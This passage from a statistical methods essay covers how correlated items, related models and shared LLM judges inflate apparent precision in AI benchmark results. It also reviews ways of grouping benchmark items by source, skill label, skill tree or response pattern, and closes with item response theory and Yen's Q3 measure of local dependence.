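Sampling more answers per question shrinks only the second term. If pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Var(x) is 1/12 and the average variance of a single answer is 1/6. Two answers per question then reduce the total variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two-thirds. Two answers to the same question have a correlation of 1/3, so 1,000 answers to 100 questions give only as much precision as 250 answers to different questions. Averaging the answers to each question first, and treating the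 question as the unit, avoids the error of counting repeated answers as independent.

The correlation can be much higher on tasks for AI agents. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, reports results for GPT-5 (2025) on tasks that take a human expert 90 minutes to three hours. The model passed about a third of these tasks every time, failed another third every time and had mixed results on the rest. If its success rate on the mixed tasks averages 50%, the correlation between attempts at the same task is about two-thirds. METR usually runs each task six times, and at that correlation six attempts at one task give about as much information as 1.4 attempts at different tasks. The true correlation may be somewhat lower, because a model that passed every attempt at a task might still fail it occasionally.

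Making a model answer deterministically doesn't help. Miller shows that if pass rates on true-or-false questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, forcing the model to give its most likely answer raises Var(x) from 1/12 to 1/4, because the model then always passes or always fails each question.

This correlation does not matter if the evaluator cares only about the exact items in the suite, perhaps because customers run those tasks every day. Attempts at a fixed item are independent evidence about that item. In the earlier example of 40 items with 800 attempts, the low p-value was sound evidence of a change on those 40 items, but not of a change in the skill they test.

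### Small benchmarks and small groups

Miller's confidence intervals rely on the central limit theorem, which implies that the mean of many independent scores is approximately normal. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that many benchmarks are too small for this approximation. They simulated 80,000 sets of results with 3 to 100 questions each. Even with 100 independent questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true value 92.5% of the time.

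The failure is most obvious when a model answers every question correctly. With 20 out of 20 correct, the naive and clustered standard errors are both zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives that Bowyer and colleagues recommend for independent questions, runs from 84% to 100%. If the 20 questions came from four passages, and the model always got either all or none of a passage's questions right, the evidence would amount to four successes out of four, and the Wilson interval's lower limit would drop to 51%.

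For clustered questions, Bowyer and colleagues gave each cluster its own success rate, scattered around the model's overall rate. Both the naive and the clustered standard errors gave inaccurate intervals when data were scarce, and only a Bayesian method was accurate at every sample size. This method weights many possible combinations of overall rate and scatter by how well each fits the number of correct answers in each cluster. Its interval is the range of overall rates that holds 95% of the weight.

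The simulation was demanding because its settings imply an average correlation within clusters of about 0.6, twice the figure for MGSM. It also favoured the Bayesian method, because the method's assumptions matched those used to generate the data. When Bowyer and colleagues changed those assumptions, the Bayesian method still generally did at least as well as the standard intervals.

Miller mostly has different benchmarks in mind from Bowyer and colleagues. Miller suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept the standard formulas for benchmarks with thousands of questions. But they add that large benchmarks often consist of small sub-tasks. An item group is one such sub-task, so a group of 40 questions on eight passages is small even if the suite has 10,000 questions. Many evaluators do less than either Miller or Bowyer and colleagues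 recommend, and *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, an overview of the available methods, describes the adoption of these methods as uneven.

### How METR handles task families

METR's time-horizon measurements show how an evaluator can deal with clusters when the result isn't a simple average. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person needs, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) describes a suite of about 230 tasks in about 80 families, each with between 1 and 20 similar tasks. For a task that takes a person time t, METR models the probability of success as

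p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the time horizon and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

When METR fits this curve, it weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. Each task in a family of 16 gets a weight of 1/4, so the family's total weight is 4. The total would be 16 if every task counted equally and 1 if every family did. The square root is a compromise between treating similar tasks as independent and treating them as copies. This weighting amounts to assuming a within-family correlation of 1/(√m + 1) for a family of m tasks, which is 0.20 for 16 tasks and 0.24 for ten. The value for ten is close to the correlation of 0.28 in MGSM's groups of ten.

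To calculate a confidence interval, METR draws families at random with replacement, then tasks within the chosen families, then attempts at the chosen tasks. It recalculates the weights and the time horizon and repeats the process. A whole family can drop out or appear twice, so the interval reflects how much the result depends on which families are in the suite. The intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction.

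A few tasks can greatly affect a model's estimated time horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 was the leading model when METR published this analysis in March. Its time horizon fell from about 12 hours to about 7 when METR excluded the publicly available tasks. METR attributes the drop mainly to RE-Bench, a set of five AI research tasks on which the model did very well.

METR resamples separately for each model, which works for one model's interval but is inefficient for comparing two. Both intervals include chance variation from which families are in the suite. Much of that variation would cancel out if the analyst drew the same families for both models and recalculated the difference each time.

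Resampling families also can't correct a curve with the wrong shape. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. In METR's curve, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, so its errors on tasks of similar length will tend to go in the same direction, even when the tasks come from different families.

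METR has since changed the suite. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measurements in November (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

### Related models as replicates

An evaluator who treats models as samples needs models that fail for different reasons. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random guessing among the wrong answers. Among 349 models on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random guessing.

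Common origins explain part of the agreement between models. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for two models from the same company and about 8 points higher for two with the same architecture. But accurate models also agreed more, whatever their origin. On HELM, two models that were each one standard deviation above average in accuracy agreed about 14 points more often than two average models, while a shared company added only 2 points. Choosing strong models from different companies is therefore not enough to make them independent.

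These percentages measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer, not how often they fail the same questions, so they are not values of ρ for the VIF formula. A response matrix of 1s and 0s doesn't record which wrong answer a model chose. Some of the agreement may also come from the questions, because a tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key can lead unrelated models to choose the same answer.

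A study can contain much less evidence than its number of models suggests. Suppose an evaluator has 12 models, four from each of three families, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.5. The VIF is 2.5, so the 12 models provide about as much evidence as five independent ones. Shuffling the labels of individual models to judge significance breaks up the families, just as shuffling items breaks up passages, so the labels of related models should move together.

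In a better design, a developer applies the same fine-tuning to five unrelated base models and measures the change in each. Errors that a model shares with its fine-tuned version largely cancel out, and the developer can shuffle labels by swapping "before" and "after" within each pair. Five pairs allow 32 arrangements, so a one-sided p-value can be as low as 0.03.

### Shared graders

Many evaluators use a language model, called a judge, to grade other models' answers. People can also be shared graders. Newsroom America reports that in one of METR's new tasks, models designed evaluations and METR's staff scored them. The scores therefore all depended on what one organization's staff considered useful.

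A judge that shares a model's mistakes will mark them as correct. Kim and colleagues tested this by using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and a weaker model answers 60, including 57 that the judge also gets right. Both are wrong on 17 questions. If they choose the same wrong answer on 60% of these, the judge credits the model with 67 correct answers instead of 60. In Kim and colleagues' data, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

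This is a bias, so adding more questions doesn't remove it. Comparing two models doesn't remove it either, because its size depends on each model's accuracy and relationship to the judge. Kim and colleagues recommend checking every combination of model and judge against trusted answers.

Adding judges helps less than it seems to. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested ten judges, built from five small open models with two prompts each, on 1,133 pairs of responses where the better response was known. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten gave about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges.

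Treating every vote as separate evidence changed some conclusions. In samples of 100 pairs from one category of questions, a test that pooled all 1,000 votes found a significant difference between preferred and rejected responses 79% of the time, while a test that counted each pair once found one 52% of the time. On mathematics questions, the two tests almost always agreed.

More capable judges shared more of their errors. Three leading models from three companies were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes them equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. A panel of six leading judges and five weaker ones was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but this greater independence didn't make it more accurate. Its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

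Hossain and colleagues don't identify the cause of the high correlation, but mistakes in the reference labels could explain much of it. If 4% of the labels were wrong and each judge independently erred on another 4% of pairs, the judges would be marked wrong together on nearly all the mislabelled pairs, and the correlation would be about 0.46. Label mistakes matter less for weaker judges, whose own errors far outnumber them. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of automated judge. It lists overly literal reading, unstated grading conventions and disagreement among the human raters as possible reasons, but its data can't distinguish between them.

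An evaluator with several judges should combine their grades for each item before calculating a standard error. This deals with random disagreement among the judges, but not with errors they all make.

### The general factor

The comparison between genes and items is weakest for background correlation, which is the correlation between members of a group and everything outside it. Laboratories normalize gene-expression data by adjusting each sample to make its overall signal comparable with the others'. If every gene looks 10% brighter in one sample, normalization removes the difference. This largely explains why Wu and Smyth found almost no average correlation across all genes.

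Evaluators don't usually make such an adjustment, because they want to know the overall level. A strong model does better than a weak one on most items, so most items correlate across models. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), who collected results for 65 models on 109,564 items, cite earlier findings that a small number of underlying abilities often explains language models' performance. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes an index that combines many benchmarks into a single capability number for each model. The index assumes a general factor and doesn't prove that one exists, but it would be of little use if models' strengths on different benchmarks were unrelated.

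The strength of the factor depends on which models the evaluator includes. In the earlier example, the models passed 40% or 80% of items, and any two items had a correlation of 0.17. If the models had passed 55% or 65% instead, the correlation between the same items would have been 0.01. An evaluator who estimates correlation from a leaderboard of weak and strong models will get a figure far too high for comparing versions of one model.

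Whether a general factor distorts a competitive test depends on three average correlations: between items in the group (ρ_in), between items outside it (ρ_out), and between an item in the group and one outside (ρ_between). If all items have variance σ² and both sets are large, the difference between their means has a variance of roughly

σ²(ρ_in + ρ_out − 2ρ_between).

The first two terms are the variances of the two means, and the last subtracts what the means have in common.

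| Situation | ρ_in | ρ_out | ρ_between | Variance of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated gene set, normalized data | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.05σ² |
| General factor with equal effect on all items | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| The same, with extra correlation in the group | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.05σ² |
| General factor with a stronger effect on the group | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.09σ² |

If the factor affects all items equally, it cancels out, leaving only the noise of individual items, which shrinks as the sets grow. But CAMERA's VIF would still include the factor. For 100 items in a suite of 1,000, with all three correlations at 0.30, CAMERA's standard error would be about five times too large, and the test would miss nearly every real difference.

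When the group has extra correlation, only the excess of 0.05 remains, and the result is the same as for the gene set. Researchers in educational testing call this excess *local dependence*, meaning correlation between items that overall ability doesn't explain. In a competitive test, this is the correlation that should increase the standard error.

In the last row, each item in the group has a correlation of 0.7 with general ability, compared with 0.4 for each item outside it. The remaining variance is (0.7 − 0.4)²σ², and adding items can't reduce it. Any change in general ability will therefore move the group more than the rest of the suite. Suppose a developer trains a model for longer and its scores on multi-step reasoning rise more than its scores on factual recall. A competitive test may correctly detect that reasoning gained more, but the difference could come entirely from improved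 general ability, with no effect specific to reasoning.

This problem remains when an evaluator compares only two models. Their difference in general ability is then a fixed amount rather than a source of sampling error, and it cancels only if it affects both sets of items equally. In a self-contained test it doesn't cancel, because there is no second mean to subtract. With several models as replicates and ρ_in at 0.30, even an unlimited number of items would provide only as much information as 3.3 independent ones.

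Subtracting each model's overall score from its item scores imitates the normalization of gene data. If the items then have equal variances, the average correlation between pairs of the N items is −1/(N − 1), which is practically zero for a large suite. But the subtraction removes the same amount from all of a model's item scores, so it fully removes the general factor only when that factor affects all items equally. Otherwise, the evaluator needs to use models outside the comparison to estimate how strongly each item depends on general ability, then test whether the group of items changed more than that dependence predicts.

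## Forming item groups

A group test takes its list of items as given, so even a careful test can measure something other than the intended skill. If a model can answer half of a suite's "multi-step reasoning" items from memory, a significant gain on the group is weak evidence of better reasoning. Evaluators can choose the items in three main ways.

| Basis | Input | Procedure | Output | Typical failure |
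|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared source | Records of each item's passage, template, code repository or original problem | Put items with the same source together | Groups that don't overlap | A defect or quirk of the source looks like a lack of skill |
| Label | The item's text, sometimes with its solution | People or a model name the skill or risk, then merge similar names | Groups that often overlap, or a tree | The label gives the topic, not what makes the item hard |
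| Response pattern | The response matrix | Factor analysis or clustering | Groups without names | The items share an answer or a format, and the analyst names a skill |

### Shared source

Many benchmarks record the source of each item, so an evaluator can group items by source without judging what they test. These groups are the natural clusters for computing a standard error, but they correspond poorly to abilities. Of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, 231 come from Django, a toolkit for building websites. A low score on those tasks could reflect weak debugging, unfamiliarity with Django's code or a faulty test setup.

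An item can also belong to two groups. A translated problem belongs with its other translations and with other problems in the same language. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026), a study of how language models' reasoning fails, was limited by how few problems its non-English items came from. Two problems supplied 57 of the 142 items in its comparison with human raters, including every item in Bengali and Telugu. In Bengali, an automated inspector recorded a failure type called "Collapse" in 83.9% of cases, and human raters recorded it in 12.9%.

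The study traced that gap to a defective problem about spotted puppies rather than to a weakness in Bengali. The inspector and the raters disagreed in the same way about the Chinese version. One reviewer noted that the model had included 702 puppies in the total but counted none of them as spotted, because the problem never mentioned their spots. The study's check of the numbers in each version missed the defect because the numbers matched in every language.

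A problem's difficulty can differ between translations. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared which items were hard in different translations of MGSM and MMLU. In MGSM, the European languages had similar patterns of difficulty, and Telugu and Swahili differed most from the rest. In MMLU, German and Chinese had the most similar patterns. An evaluator should therefore record both the problem and the language for each item instead of assuming that one of them explains the results.

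When the records are missing, the evaluator has to infer shared sources from the text. Huang, Zhang and Chang (2026), in *A Dual-Dimensional LLM Framework for Automated Item Incidental Content Similarity Analysis*, developed a method for doing this in educational tests. A language model rates each pair of items for similarity of structure (S₁), such as format and sentence patterns, and similarity of meaning (S₂), such as the scenario. The overall similarity is

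S = w₁S₁ + w₂S₂, where w₁ + w₂ = 1.

Two addition problems about parents giving a child money would score high on both, even if the numbers differed. The ratings matched signs of unwanted local dependence more closely than older measures based on shared words or text embeddings did. But Huang and colleagues designed the method for tests of people, and items that feel repetitive to a student aren't necessarily ones that language models pass or fail together.

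### Skill and risk labels

A label describes what an item is supposed to test. MMLU groups its questions by subject, and safety suites often group prompts by risk, such as weapons or fraud. A prompt can involve more than one risk. For example, a request for help breaking into a hospital's computers involves both cybercrime and physical danger, so a scheme that allows only one label per prompt will leave it out of a group where it belongs.

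Having people label every item in a large suite is expensive, so researchers increasingly use language models. For *SkillEval*, GPT-4o-mini read each question and listed two to four skills. It was instructed to avoid vague labels such as "problem solving". The researchers converted the resulting 13,276 different skill names into text embeddings and clustered them into 100 groups. An item belongs to 1.5 groups on average. Group sizes vary widely, with 36% of groups containing fewer than ten items and one, about judging whether nested statements are true, containing 1,880.

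Three engineers checked 780 of the assignments, and a majority accepted 83.6% of them. They judged whether a question needed the skill assigned to it, but not whether the list had left out other skills. They saw revised names for the groups, so the acceptance rate may not hold for the original names, some of which fit poorly. For example, the "Quadratic Formula" group includes a question that asks for the largest possible value of (a + b)/a for given ranges of a and b and doesn't require the quadratic formula.

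The labels also changed when the labelling model was given the solution. Word overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.73 between two runs without solutions but only 0.37 between runs with and without them. A second model favoured neither set of labels overall, so neither is clearly the right one.

The researchers then tested whether a model's estimated skill predicted its accuracy on new items with the same skill label. After they adjusted for overall accuracy, the average correlation was 0.35, compared with 0.22 when they shuffled the skill labels within each benchmark. But the correlation fell to 0.02 when they adjusted for accuracy on the benchmarks' 38 existing subtasks, so the 100 new skills added almost no predictive information beyond those subtasks.

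### Skill trees

A fixed set of labels can be too broad to locate a weakness or too narrow to describe one. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, avoid choosing a single level of detail by building a tree in four steps:

1. A language model describes the ability that each item requires.
2. An embedding model turns each description into a vector.
3. A clustering algorithm splits the items into groups, then keeps splitting each group. At each split, it chooses the number of groups that separates the vectors best.
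4. A language model names each group by summarizing the names of the groups below it.

On MATH, a set of competition problems, GPT-4o mini solved 75.1% of the items about combinations and arrangements but 49.1% of those that use trigonometry to analyse shapes.

To find weaknesses, Zeng and colleagues move down the tree and use a binomial test to check whether each group's accuracy is below a chosen threshold. They report a group only if all its sufficiently large subgroups also fall below the threshold. So if a model does badly at abstract algebra but well at arithmetic, the method won't report "algebra" as the weakness.

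The binomial tests aren't corrected for the number of groups tested, and they treat items as independent. For a group of 100 items with an average pairwise correlation (ρ) of 0.05, a test at a nominal 5% level would wrongly classify the group as weak about 25% of the time when its true accuracy equals the threshold. Still, the groups identified as weak generally had low accuracy on new items, including items from another mathematics benchmark.

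The names of a tree's groups can also be misleading. In data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, one group was labelled "inclusive and ethical communication". Small models such as Zephyr-7B and Alpaca 13B ranked well above GPT-4 on it. When Zeng and colleagues read the items, they found many toxic requests, for which voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused. The scores measured voters' preferences about refusals, and a reader who saw only the label would have drawn nearly the opposite conclusion.

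*CRAFT* (2026) builds a similar tree from grading rubrics and checks whether its categories are distinct. Another model repeatedly assigns a sample of the smaller groups to the proposed larger ones. If a group's assignment keeps changing, the larger categories probably overlap, and the system revises them until the assignments are stable. This makes the labels more consistent, but consistent labels can still have little to do with why other models fail.

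### Curated gene sets

Biologists have labelled genes systematically since 1998, when researchers studying fruit flies, mice and yeast founded the Gene Ontology, a shared vocabulary for what genes do. Curators read published experiments and assign terms to genes. A gene with a specific term also gets every broader term above it, so the set for DNA repair includes genes that repair double-strand breaks. MSigDB, a database that grew out of the first GSEA catalogue, combines Gene Ontology sets with known pathways, results of published experiments and computed sets.

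Gene-set collections exist before an analyst's experiment begins, but some of their sets are derived from expression data. The first GSEA catalogue, for example, included 427 sets computed from expression patterns in other samples. Groups of benchmark items derived from a response matrix can be just as legitimate if the responses come from models other than the ones being tested.

Gene sets overlap heavily, so a single change in gene expression can make many sets significant. To reduce this repetition, MSigDB's curators condensed more than 4,000 sets into 50 "hallmark" sets. Evaluators who allow several skills per item should expect the same repetition, and should check how many items two significant groups share before counting them as separate findings.

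Annotation quality also varies. The Gene Ontology records the evidence for each annotation, so analysts can exclude those that software assigned without a curator's review. Evaluators could similarly record whether a person or a model assigned each label, and whether the labeller had seen the solution. But an item's label may be less stable than a gene's, because two models can solve the same problem differently. For example, an item may require reasoning from one model but only recall from another that has memorized the relevant theorem.

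### Patterns in the response matrix

Response-based methods group items that the same models tend to pass, regardless of what the items are meant to test. Factor analysis, a common choice, explains the correlations between item scores with a few hidden dimensions called factors. An item's loading on a factor measures how strongly its score depends on that factor.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* used this method to find the three groups in the bAbI deduction task. The researchers calculated each item's loadings on the three strongest factors and clustered items with similar loadings. One cluster contained all 240 items with the answer "sheep". Another contained 326 of the 332 "wolf" items, and the third contained all the "mouse" items and nearly all the "cat" items. (The published counts add up to 1,021, although the analysis covered 1,000 items.) All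 the items require the same kind of deduction, so it would be wrong to interpret the clusters as three deduction skills.

The same paper found a more plausible pattern in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Its four main factors didn't follow subject areas. GPT-5 read the 100 items with the largest loadings on each factor and proposed names, which the researchers revised:

- formal, quantitative, multi-step modelling
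- recall of domain knowledge and simple reasoning
- conceptual understanding and explanation
- applied synthesis and judgement about cases

Two physics questions, one about what electric and magnetic fields produce together and one that requires calculations about a laser, differed in their strongest factor. Scores on the modelling items also correlated with scores on two outside tests of science and mathematics, as the researchers had predicted. But the researchers treat the factor names as exploratory. One reason for caution is that, in a separate analysis of MMLU, four of the five factors received exactly the same names as the four in MMLU-Pro. The two benchmarks may share a structure, or GPT-5 and the researchers may have described different factors in familiar terms.

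In *JE-IRT*, Yao, Jarvis and colleagues (2025) also found that MMLU's subjects only partly match response patterns. They combined the text of the questions with results from 112 models and sorted the questions into 57 clusters, to match the number of subjects in MMLU. The agreement between clusters and subjects was about 0.4, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical groupings. Many subjects were spread over several clusters. For example, a virology question about how common a disease is resembled arithmetic questions because it requires a calculation.

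In other studies, grouping items by response pattern reproduced the original benchmarks. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) fitted three factors to results from 5,055 models on 858 items from six benchmarks, and items from the same benchmark had similar loadings. One factor depended mainly on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, so the researchers named it "misconception resistance", but it could also reflect TruthfulQA's style of question. The factors were stable across random splits of the data, but a factor caused by question style would be stable too.

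*FailureScope* (2026) found the opposite. It grouped 1,253 hard tasks mainly by which of 18 models failed them, and 86.7% of the clusters contained tasks from at least two benchmarks. These clusters were much clearer than those the researchers got after shuffling each model's results across tasks. But shuffling also removes the tendency of some tasks to be hard for every model, so the comparison doesn't show that the clusters reflect separate skills.

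Eighteen models are also few for this purpose. The 1,253 tasks form over 780,000 pairs, and even if the scores were roughly normal and completely unrelated, several hundred pairs would have correlations above 0.7. Adding models reduces this noise but creates another problem if they vary widely in size. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) warns that factors can easily capture model scale by accident. For example, a factor named "reasoning" might only separate large models from small ones.

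### Neighbouring items that share an answer

Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, examined this kind of error on a much larger scale than the bAbI study. They used results from 1,348 models on 5,761 items in BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of reasoning tasks. Their method places models and items on a two-dimensional map. If p is the probability that a model passes an item,

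log(p / (1 − p)) = θ + β − d,

where θ is the model's overall performance, β is how easy the item is, and d is the distance between the two on the map. Items close together on the map are at similar distances from every model, so the same models do unexpectedly well or badly on them.

Each item in Navigation, a BBH task, is a question about whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point. The 250 items formed two separate groups on the map, one with the 145 items whose correct answer is "No" and the other with the 105 whose correct answer is "Yes".

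Luo and colleagues measured this pattern across BBH by finding each item's ten nearest neighbours within its task and counting how many had the same correct answer as the item. They rescaled the result so that 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 means all the neighbours share the item's answer. They then refitted the map, first allowing each model to do better or worse on items with a particular correct answer, then allowing that tendency to differ between tasks.

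| Type of answer | Items | Original map | Adjusted for answers | Adjusted for answers in each task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or No | 937 | 0.96 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| True or False | 250 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Valid or Invalid | 250 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Letter of an option | 4,074 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| Number | 250 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

The pattern was very strong for the three types with two possible answers, which make up a quarter of the items, and much weaker for the rest. In Web of Lies, a task about who is telling the truth, one model passed all 122 items with the answer "Yes" and none of the 128 with the answer "No". Another model did the reverse, yet their overall scores were nearly the same, at 49% and 51%. Always answering "Yes" would produce the first model's results, and always answering "No" would produce the second's, but the data record only whether each answer was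 correct.

At least part of the grouping by answer comes from the scoring method. In a separate experiment with 18 models on four benchmarks, scoring the option labels instead of the options' text strengthened this grouping, even with identical prompts. "Yes" and "No" items might also differ in what they require.

The effect on rankings can be large. Two models, versions of Phi and DeepSeek, had 3,253 and 3,239 correct answers, but on 2,158 items only one of them was right. When Luo and colleagues removed the estimated effect of correct answers from the scores, Phi fell from 396th to 814th and DeepSeek rose from 344th to 97th. This example is extreme, since the median model moved 61 places. The result also depends on the adjustment. With separate answer effects for each task, the median move was 22 places, and Phi and DeepSeek ranked 615th and 229th.

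The adjusted ranking isn't necessarily more accurate. In the separate experiment, Luo and colleagues compared rankings based on option labels with a ranking based on the options' text. For 17 of the models, the adjustment reduced the correlation between the two rankings from 0.98 to 0.88. They argue that evaluators should first decide what the score is meant to measure, such as performance under the conditions in which people will use the model.

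The map still contained useful information after the adjustment. In a smaller analysis of 100 models, adding it to the task and answer effects improved predictions of missing results in all ten trials. Some of the remaining structure may well reflect skills, but an evaluator has to read the items and look for other explanations first. If someone had found the 145 "No" items in Navigation by clustering and called them "spatial reasoning", any model that became more inclined to answer "No" would appear to have improved at spatial reasoning. Giving "Yes" and "No" items equal total weight in a group prevents this, and both one-sided models in Web of Lies would then score exactly 50%.

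### Testing groups on other models and items

Using the same results to form a group and to test it is circular. Suppose retraining has no effect on any of 1,000 items, and the changes in their scores are independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The 40 largest changes will still average about 2.15. An ordinary test on those items would put their mean 13.6 standard errors above zero, although new attempts at the same items would show no average change.

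Clustering can introduce the same bias less obviously. If the response matrix includes the two models being compared, their chance successes and failures help determine which items are grouped together. Leaving out both models and their close relatives while forming the groups removes this problem.

Results from one set of models also may not apply to another. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* looked for items on which supposedly stronger models did worse than weaker ones. In GSM8K, it flagged 3.79% of items when all the models came from one family, Qwen2.5, and 28.13% when they came from several families. An analyst who grouped the flagged items would have formed very different groups in the two cases.

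Researchers can split models by developer to test whether a pattern holds for other models. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* divided its models this way, selected the most extreme item groups in one half, and tested whether they also stood out in the other. A random split would have made the test easier to pass, because related models could appear in both halves.

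Another option is to leave out one model family at a time. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) did this with a questionnaire in which models described themselves. The same five factors appeared each time, but removing 12–16% of the models changed them somewhat. Because it used only 25 models and 240 questions, the paper doesn't claim that the structure is independent of the models used. The five-factor structure also fitted poorly in a confirmatory test with 100 questions, scoring 0.65 on an index where 1 is a perfect fit and researchers usually want at least 0.90.

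Testing a claim about a skill also requires new items, because other models could pass or fail the original items together for some accidental reason. Labels and trees provide a way to place a new item in a group, but a cluster of response patterns does so only after someone describes what its items have in common. The description should come from people or models who haven't seen the results. The study that split its models by developer paired 50 unusual items from each benchmark with similar ordinary ones, then had two language models describe the content of the items without telling them which were unusual.

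New items from a familiar benchmark are an easier test than items from a new one. *SkillEval* trained its system on three of its five benchmarks, then used it to choose a model for each question in the other two. On one of those two, the system did about as well as the strongest single model. On the other, which tests whether models follow detailed instructions, the chosen model was right 41% of the time, compared with 44% for a random choice and 73% for the strongest model. The system had no training items for 14 of the 62 skills in that benchmark, but most of the benchmark's items involved only skills it had trained on.

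Splitting the data makes every estimate noisier. An evaluator with 29 models would have about 15 in each half, a small number for either finding groups or testing them. A developer could instead form groups from a public archive such as OpenEval, publish the items in each group, and then test the groups on its own models, as long as the archive doesn't contain those models or closely related ones.

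## When a group can be reported as one score

A group can replicate on new models and new items and still not be worth scoring separately, because its score may be too noisy to use or may only repeat what the suite average already shows. Educational testers have worked on this problem for decades, because schools and licensing boards want separate marks for mathematics and science from a single exam. Most of the methods below come from their field, and AI researchers have begun to use several.

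### Item response theory

Item response theory is a family of statistical models that predict whether a test taker will pass an item from the test taker's ability and the item's properties. In the simplest version, the one-parameter model, difficulty is the only property. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, give it in a form equivalent to

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ)),

where θ is the test taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty, both on the same scale. A language model whose ability equals the difficulty passes half the time. One extra unit of ability raises the chance to 73%, and two raise it to 88%.

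*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses a three-parameter version. It adds a minimum chance of passing, to allow for lucky guesses, and a *discrimination*, which sets how sharply an item separates weaker from stronger models. A model's estimated ability then depends on which items it passes as well as how many. Two models each passed 83.3% of the items in WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, but their estimated abilities were 1.2 and 0.6 because the first did better on the harder items.

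All these versions assume *local independence*, which means that among test takers of equal ability, passing one item is unrelated to passing another. Violations of this assumption are called local dependence.

Christensen, Makransky and Horton (2017), in *Critical Values for Yen's Q3*, distinguish two causes of correlation between items beyond what the general skill explains. In the first, the answer to one item determines the answer to another. For example, a person who can walk several miles can also walk one, and a questionnaire may ask practically the same thing twice in different words. In the second, a group of items measures a narrower skill or a separate aspect of the general one. An evaluator would want to remove items in the first case and might want to report the group as one score in the second. Ignoring either kind of correlation makes a test look more reliable than it is.

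### Measuring local dependence with Q3

The usual measure is Q3, which the psychometrician Wendy Yen proposed in 1984. The analyst fits the model, predicts each test taker's chance of passing each item, and subtracts that chance from the actual result to get the residual. If the chance was 73%, the residual is 0.27 after a pass and −0.73 after a failure. Q3 for two items is the correlation between their residuals across all test takers.

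Li and colleagues calculated Q3 for five benchmarks, after fitting their model to results from at least 3,467 language models on each. The averages were close to zero, and Li and colleagues concluded that local independence holds reasonably well and that the few strongly dependent item pairs probably share a template or topic. The last two columns of the table show the results of applying the VIF formula to these averages.

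| Benchmark | Items | Average Q3 | Pairs more than 0.20 above the average | VIF for all items | Equivalent independent items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 5,600 | 0.004 | 1.0% | about 23 | about 240 |
| GSM8K | 1,306 | 0.002 | 0.2% | about 4 | about 360 |
| TruthfulQA | 627 | 0.011 | 2.1% | about 8 | about 80 |
| ARC | 839 | 0.011 | 1.1% | about 10 | about 80 |
| WinoGrande | 1,045 | 0.007 | 0.8% | about 8 | about 125 |

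Even an average as small as 0.004 gives a VIF of about 5 in a 1,000-item group (1 + 999 × 0.004). The conclusion is still reasonable for Li and colleagues' purpose, which is to estimate ability from a short test that adapts to each model. Their test needs only 41 items from HellaSwag, which gives a VIF of 1.16. But the conclusion doesn't justify ignoring dependence when an evaluator averages a thousand items.

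An average Q3 near zero is also weak evidence of independence, because the method almost guarantees it. The analyst estimates ability from the same items, so the estimate absorbs most of what they all share, and the average is slightly negative even when the items are locally independent. *Examining Clinical Opinion and Experience Regarding Utilization of Plain Radiography*, a study of a questionnaire for chiropractors, quotes Yen's approximation for this average, −1/(n − 1) for n items. That is about −0.001 for 1,000 items, but about −0.009 for the subsets of about 105 to 112 items to which Li and colleagues fitted their model. If they also calculated Q3 within those subsets, HellaSwag's average is about 0.013 higher than expected under independence, and the VIF for 1,000 such items would be about 14 instead of 5.

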